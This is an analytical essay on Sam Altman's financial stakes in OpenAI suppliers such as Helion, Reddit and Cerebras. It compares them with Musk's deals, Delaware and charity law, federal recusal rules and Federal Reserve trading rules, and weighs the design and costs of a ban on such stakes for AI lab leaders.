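Both readings are partly right. The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI can turn down its chief executive when billions of dollars of his money are at stake, which many sceptics would not have predicted. But it does little to show that OpenAI would have chosen Helion, or given it a contract this large, if Altman had never brought it up. Records showing that the board had compared Helion with other suppliers, using advice from people who don't report to Altman, would largely settle this, but OpenAI has published none.

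The overseeing stage may be the most awkward one. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion began hedging in September 2026 about how soon it expects to sell fusion electricity. If the delays continue, OpenAI will have to choose between waiting, renegotiating and looking elsewhere. Looking elsewhere could lower Helion's next valuation, and with it the value of Altman's stake. OpenAI has not said who will make that choice, and unless the board does, it will probably fall to people who work for Altman.

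### Reddit

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Reddit that gave it access to the site's posts. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent board had approved it. Most people would have concluded that Altman had not taken part in the deal.

Altman did take part in negotiating the $200 million deal. Under cross-examination two years later, he said that the board had asked him to because he had the most context. He said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and Taylor also testified that OpenAI made it to avoid litigation (Lopatto, 2026). According to Reuters, Altman told the court that "I had other people in the room with me" and that the board was to approve any final terms.

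Musk's lawyer accused Altman of leading the talks, which the testimony doesn't establish. The chief operating officer may well have led them with Altman present. But the 2024 announcement didn't disclose that Altman, whose Reddit stake was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, had helped negotiate the deal, which is what a Reddit or OpenAI investor would most have wanted to know. Reddit's shares rose by about a tenth after the announcement, a gain of around $60 million on a holding of $600 million.

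The board had a reasonable motive for involving Altman. A lawsuit over training data could have cost OpenAI far more than $200 million, and he had sat on Reddit's board until 2022. However, the board could have asked him for a briefing before the talks began. Altman called the arrangement a standard recusal, although he was absent only from the last step. If that is how OpenAI uses the word, he may also have taken part in earlier steps in the other cases where it gave assurances that he "was recused".

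### Oklo

Altman handled Oklo, which is developing small nuclear fission reactors, better by stepping down as chairman before any deal with OpenAI. He had become chairman in 2015 and took the company public in 2024 by merging it with a shell company he led. In April 2025 he gave up the chair to "avoid conflict of interest" and let Oklo make energy deals with OpenAI. Oklo is not among the nine OpenAI business partners on the list shown in court, which suggests that the two companies had made no deal by then.

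Altman left Oklo's board before there was a contract, but he stayed on Helion's for about two years after the first one. Leaving a board ends a director's divided loyalties, but not his financial interest. Altman did not have to sell his Oklo shares when he stepped down as chair, and a large contract with OpenAI would still benefit him as a shareholder.

### Musk's companies and the SolarCity ruling

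Elon Musk, who accused Altman of self-dealing, has much larger conflicts of his own. He controls xAI, an AGI lab, along with several companies that have bought, merged with or invested in one another. A court has ruled on whether the process and price of one of these deals were fair, while no court has done so for Altman's deals.

In 2016 Tesla, Musk's electric car company, agreed to buy the solar panel installer SolarCity for about $2.6 billion in shares. Musk chaired SolarCity, two of his cousins ran it, and he owned about 22% of each company. He stayed out of the Tesla board's vote, and shareholders without a conflict approved the purchase by a wide margin. Some shareholders sued anyway, arguing that Tesla had bailed out a failing business.

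Delaware's Court of Chancery, the main American court for company disputes, ruled for Musk in April 2022 under a test called entire fairness, which covers both the process and the price. Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights criticized the process. Musk had repeatedly pressed the board to consider SolarCity and had talked to Tesla's bankers about the deal, which made him "more involved in the process than a conflicted fiduciary should be". Tesla's board had also not set up an independent committee. But the other directors had cut the price after the bankers found that SolarCity was short of cash, and Slights concluded that Tesla had paid a fair price. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in June 2023.

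The SolarCity case closely resembles Helion's. Musk proposed the deal, vouched for it and then abstained, and the judge treated that as a defect in the process. Musk won because the judge found the price fair. SolarCity's shares traded on a stock exchange, so the court had a market price to start from. Helion has no revenue and no traded shares, and within about 18 months it was valued at $5.4 billion in one round, $35 billion in a proposal and $15.5 billion in another round. A judge would have great difficulty deciding what price was fair, which makes the comparison less reassuring for OpenAI.

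Musk also had less to gain from an overpayment than Altman does. Musk owned 22% of both Tesla and SolarCity, so for each dollar Tesla overpaid, he would have lost about 22 cents as a Tesla shareholder and gained about 22 cents through SolarCity. For each dollar OpenAI overpaid Helion, Altman would gain about 31 cents through Helion and lose next to nothing through OpenAI.

Musk's more recent deals have had weaker checks. In March 2025 xAI merged with X, his social network, in a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. He controlled both, and according to press reports at the time he did not ask xAI's investors to approve the deal. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the company should invest in xAI. More voted for than against, but so many abstained that the proposal fell short of a majority. The vote wasn't binding, so the decision was left to the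 board, and in January 2026 Tesla announced an investment of about $2 billion. A month later SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk had voting control of both companies, and since neither was listed then, they did not have to tell the public how their directors had reviewed the price.

By that standard OpenAI's procedures are strict, because someone other than Altman makes the final decision and has refused him. Tesla's shareholders would now find it hard to bring another case like SolarCity, because the company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and in 2025 adopted a rule that only investors with at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars, can sue on its behalf.

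## What a ban would have to specify, and what it would cost

OpenAI Group is a Delaware corporation. Delaware law lets a chief executive own part of a supplier, and it protects deals between the two companies if they are properly approved. *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) widened that protection. A court may not undo a deal or award damages because an officer had an interest in it, as long as the directors knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by an informed vote of disinterested shareholders has the same effect. If neither group approves, the deal has to be fair to the company.

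The protection applies even if the officer proposed or negotiated the deal, as long as the directors knew that too. Altman could therefore vouch for Helion and join the Reddit talks without putting either contract at legal risk. An interested person's role in choosing a director doesn't, on its own, count against that director.

Listed companies get a further advantage, according to *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026). Delaware's amended law presumes that a director who meets the stock exchange's independence criteria is disinterested, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. OpenAI would gain this presumption by going public. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026. They also apply to past deals, except in court cases already pending on 17 February 2025, according to *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted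 Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). OpenAI's 2024 agreements with Helion and Reddit could therefore qualify for the amendments' protections.

The same act makes it harder for shareholders to find out what the directors knew. They can inspect minutes and board papers, but to get emails and similar messages they must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence. If OpenAI employees raised doubts about Helion on Slack and nobody told the board, a shareholder would have trouble getting those messages.

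### Charity law is stricter

American tax law has separate rules for private foundations and public charities (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, faces a tax on self-dealing that in practice forbids almost any transaction with an insider, even one that benefits the foundation. A public charity's insiders face a tax only on "excess benefits", meaning any value they receive beyond the value of what the charity gets in return.

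Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation files its tax returns as a public charity, so the looser test applies. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, the calculation includes benefits from every entity the charity controls. An overpriced contract between OpenAI Group and Helion might count, though tax lawyers could argue over whether a gain for Helion is a gain for Altman. A fairly priced contract would not count, however much it raised Helion's next valuation.

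California's nonprofit law goes further. Under section 5233, a deal in which a charity's director has a material financial interest is self-dealing unless it meets one of several tests. One is approval by the attorney general or a court, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* explains. Another requires the board to investigate and conclude that the charity could not reasonably have got a better arrangement elsewhere. OpenAI has published no such comparison for Helion. But the section covers deals signed by charities incorporated in California, while the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation and its for-profit company signs the contracts.

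A ban would be stricter than Delaware corporate law or the rules for public charities, because it would forbid a lab head's stake in a company that deals with the lab, even if the price was fair and independent directors had approved the deal.

### The federal conflict-of-interest law

Federal officials face a stricter recusal rule. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), usually called section 208, makes it a crime for them to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which they have a financial interest. Taking part includes recommending and advising, as well as supervising a subordinate who works on the matter, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). An official who brought Helion to an agency and vouched for it, as Altman did at OpenAI, would probably have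 needed a waiver to avoid breaking the law.

The regulations also distinguish broad policy from decisions aimed at an identifiable group of companies. At a lab, a similar rule would let an executive with a stake in a fusion company decide how much electricity to buy, but not whether to favour fusion companies.

Section 208 lets officials own any investment, and the person who appoints an official can waive its restrictions by deciding in advance that an interest is too small to affect the official's work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received waivers although he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, about the number of startups Altman has backed. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), the government ethics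 scholar Kathleen Clark calls them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answers that the Office of Government Ethics approved them and that the job cost him a lot of money. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and Craft did sell more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own.

It is hard to tell how well section 208 works. A case-tracking page for that part of the U.S. Code lists two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. So few could mean that officials obey the law, that prosecutors rarely enforce it, or that waivers cover the difficult cases.

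### The Federal Reserve's trading rules

The Federal Reserve comes closer to a ban. Two of its regional presidents, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, retired in 2021 after disclosing their 2020 trades. An official report later found that the trades created an "appearance of a conflict of interest", according to Fortune (2024).

The Federal Reserve's *FOMC formally adopts comprehensive new rules for investment and trading activity* (2022) sets out the response. Senior officials, their spouses and their minor children may not buy individual stocks or funds that concentrate on one industry. They may not hold individual bonds, cryptocurrencies, commodities or foreign currencies. They must give 45 days' notice of a trade, get approval and keep what they buy for at least a year. Officials already in office had 12 months to sell forbidden holdings, and new officials get six months. The policy (Federal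 Reserve, 2022), reaffirmed in January 2026, allows a waiver for an individual holding only in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

The Fed generally lets its officials keep ordinary shares they already own and only forbids new purchases. But older rules bar them from owning bank stocks, so they must sell the assets that the Fed's decisions affect most directly.

At first the Fed relied on officials to report honestly. In 2023 the Fed's Office of Inspector General found that ethics officers did not verify disclosure forms, and that the new rules did not cover hundreds of people with access to confidential information (*The Board Can Further Enhance the Design and Effectiveness of the FOMC's*). The Fed agreed to make changes, and its policy now requires senior officials to submit brokerage statements.

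Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, broke the rules anyway. Veiga (2025) reports in *Now that she's retired from the Fed* that her disclosures for 2024 listed more than a dozen trades in individual stocks, some close to interest-rate meetings. Kugler said her husband had made some of the trades without her knowledge. The rules didn't prevent the trades, but they made them clear violations, and the Fed referred the case to its inspector general.

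Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, is a more encouraging example. He had promised to sell roughly $150 million of holdings, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Reuters' *Incoming Fed chair Warsh details first round of asset divestments* (2026) reports that these included at least $100 million in a private fund. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification* (2026), due three months after his confirmation, Warsh certified that he had completed every sale on time, without a section 208 waiver, and had stayed out of affected matters in the meantime. The evidence from the Fed covers only compliance, though, and nobody has shown that the Fed sets interest rates any better as a result.

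### Do public companies already do this?

The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that the boards of public companies typically bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures. If so, a ban would only hold AGI labs to ordinary business practice.

The statement is probably too strong. Delaware law and the SEC's rules don't bar executives from investing in companies that deal with their employer. They provide for deals with executives' companies by setting out how to approve and disclose them. In 2022, for example, Amazon agreed to buy rocket launches from Blue Origin, a company owned by Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos. Executives' contracts often restrict outside jobs and stakes in competitors, but many let them manage their own passive investments.

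Google takes a middle course in its code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind. It tells staff to avoid investing in competitors or business partners when the investment might lead them to act against Google's interests. This leaves a lot to the judgement of staff, who have to weigh the size of the stake, both as a share of the company and relative to their own wealth, and whether they can influence Google's dealings with the company. Anthropic's best-known safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. This guards against pressure from shareholders but wouldn't stop an executive from owning part of a supplier.

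The *Journal*'s broader point about pay is more convincing. Chief executives of large listed companies usually hold much of their wealth in their own company's shares, so few boards have to deal with a portfolio like Altman's.

### How large a stake, and what kind of dealing?

Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras shows why a ban needs a size threshold. Reuters reports that Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the stake because OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras was worth $10 billion. Federal ethics rules use a dollar limit. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the exemption for small holdings of securities to $15,000, and Altman's stake was more than 200 times that. A threshold based on the share of the company owned, like the SEC's 10% disclosure threshold, would probably let him keep the stake.

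A lab could instead estimate how much the leader might gain relative to their wealth. If the contract had doubled Cerebras's value, Altman would have made $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune. But this test would be most lenient to the richest leaders, and someone would have to estimate the gain for every deal. A dollar limit on holdings is cruder but easier to enforce. It would cover Altman's Cerebras stake, and selling $3.2 million of shares would be a small sacrifice for him.

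Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company, raises a different problem because its collaboration with OpenAI reportedly involved no payment. Altman put $180 million into Retro, which then worked with OpenAI to build GPT-4b micro, a small language model that redesigns proteins. Retro wanted better versions of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell but rarely succeed. The model generated changes to two of them. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the redesigned proteins raised stem-cell markers, which are signs that a cell is changing, more than 50-fold compared with the natural versions. The result was in laboratory cells and is still a long way from a treatment.

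OpenAI said that no money changed hands, according to a January 2025 article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. But the association with OpenAI could still help Retro hire staff and raise funds, as the article noted. Altman's stake in Retro was worth $258 million at the end of 2025, $78 million more than his original investment, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from GPT-4b micro or whether he had put in more money.

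A ban on owning stakes in suppliers would not have covered Retro. To cover it, the rule would have to extend to any dealing in which the lab gives a company something valuable, including research, staff time and early access to models. Read literally, that rule would also cover every startup with a ChatGPT subscription, so the drafters should exempt products that the lab sells to anyone at a published price.

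### Old stakes and other people's holdings

Altman invested in Stripe years before OpenAI existed. A ban on new purchases would let him keep those shares, while a full ban would make him sell $633 million of them because Stripe processes OpenAI's payments. Forcing that sale seems excessive for such a weak conflict of interest.

For more serious conflicts, the lab could adapt the Fed's rule for new officials. It could treat the start of talks with a company as the day the stake becomes forbidden, and give the leader six months to sell. Until the sale, the leader would have to stay out of the matter completely, as Warsh did, and not just miss the vote. The lab could also require notice and approval for new investments, and its reviewers could refuse stakes in likely future suppliers.

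The rule should cover spouses and minor children, as the federal rules do, or it would miss the interest Altman's husband had in Stoke Space. It should also cover any fund the leader controls, though a small share in someone else's diversified fund could be exempt. Section 208 counts the interests of any organisation an official serves as a director. A similar clause would cover Altman's seat on the board of Merge Labs, where he owns no shares.

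Outside directors probably need a looser rule. A full ban could have kept Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, off OpenAI's board, even though he was one of the directors willing to fire Altman. Someone who runs a business may know enough about the industry to challenge a chief executive. An outside director can also abstain from one decision without disrupting the company, so recusal suits them better than it suits Altman. Below board level, the ban should cover the executives who choose suppliers, and disclosure is probably enough for everyone else.

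### Sale, blind trust or no deal

Selling the shares ends the conflict most cleanly. A blind trust works for shares that a trustee can easily sell and replace, because the owner eventually stops knowing what it holds. Altman's stake in Helion is too large and too hard to sell for that, and he could estimate its value from Helion's funding rounds. For the same reason, federal ethics law treats officials as still owning the assets they put into a blind trust until the trustee reports having sold them. A trustee could at least take over Altman's votes as a Helion shareholder, which would reduce his influence but not his potential gain.

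The lab can also refuse to deal with the company. The leader would then lose only what the deal would have added to the value of his shares, while the lab might lose a good supplier. The independent directors should therefore decide whether the leader sells his shares or the lab forgoes the deal. If the decision were his, he could keep his shares and leave the lab to find another supplier.

### The objections to a ban

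Altman would have strong grounds to object to a forced sale. At Helion's June 2026 valuation, his stake would be worth about $4.6 billion if he has kept all his shares. That is roughly ten times what Helion raised in its funding round that month, and about 30 times what Warsh promised to sell. If Altman had to accept a 30% discount to sell quickly, he would lose about $1.4 billion. He would also owe a lot of tax. Federal officials can postpone capital gains tax on sales that ethics rules require, according to FindLaw, but lab executives can't.

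A longer deadline would solve much of this problem. Altman could sell over several funding rounds and stay out of OpenAI's dealings with Helion until he had finished. The board would also need to know who was buying. Senators worried about the undisclosed buyers of Warsh's assets, and an OpenAI investor who paid Altman a generous price for his Helion shares would create a new conflict.

The concern about losing useful suppliers is less convincing, because a ban applies to the leader's shares and the supplier can keep its contract if the leader sells. It would make no sense to cancel a $10 billion computing deal to protect a $3.2 million stake. Helion is the difficult case, because Altman can't sell quickly and few other companies offer anything similar. But Helion hasn't delivered any electricity yet, so OpenAI would lose only an option on future power.

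A ban might also keep capable people away from the labs, since experienced founders often own parts of many startups. Warsh's sales show that a rich person will sometimes give up a portfolio for an important job, though few companies can match the Fed's prestige. Imposing a ban on a leader already in office is riskier. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. A board that told him to sell or resign could face the same revolt. This is a reason to adopt the rule before hiring a leader, or to make it a legal requirement, so that it doesn't depend on the board's ability to overrule its chief executive.

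Opponents can fairly add that one man's investments are a weak reason to regulate a whole industry. Nothing like Altman's portfolio has become public at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But if their leaders have no such stakes, the rule would barely affect them. It would affect Musk the most, since his companies are each other's customers and investors, and a ban without exceptions could force him to break up the group. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a founder who openly controls several companies needs a separate rule.

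### Paying leaders in lab equity

Altman now thinks he should have taken shares in OpenAI. Dina reports that in an interview published in October 2026, he called his lack of equity "trust-destroying" because most people don't understand why anyone would turn it down. Shares would give him a direct reason to care whether OpenAI pays too much.

Owning OpenAI shares would give Sam Altman little financial reason to stop the company from overpaying Helion. Suppose he owned 1% of OpenAI, worth about $8.5 billion at investors' early-2026 valuation of around $850 billion. For each dollar that OpenAI overpaid Helion, he would lose one cent through his OpenAI shares and gain about 31 cents through his Helion stake. He would need to own 31% of OpenAI, worth more than $260 billion, for the loss to match the gain. The $500 million investment that OpenAI rejected would have added about $9 billion to his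 paper wealth. If OpenAI had made the investment and lost all of it, his 1% share of the loss would have been $5 million.

Equity is therefore a poor substitute for selling the outside stakes, but a lab could offer shares to help compensate a leader who gives up a valuable portfolio.

It would also create a conflict with OpenAI's public mission. With a 1% stake, Altman would lose $850 million if a delay for safety reasons reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth. His interest in Helion affects energy decisions, but a stake in OpenAI would affect almost every decision he makes, including when to release a model and how much to spend on testing it, and he could hardly recuse himself from all of them. OpenAI recognized the danger in 2019, when it set up its for-profit arm and allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in it.

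Altman says that the mission would come first if it clashed with returns, and that if OpenAI's share price falls as a result, "then it falls". That promise is easier to make for someone who holds no shares in the company. OpenAI could instead pay him a large fixed salary, which would not depend on its share price or on a supplier's valuation. It paid him only about $66,000 in 2024, so it could raise his salary substantially, but even a very generous salary would be small compared with what he stands to make from Helion.
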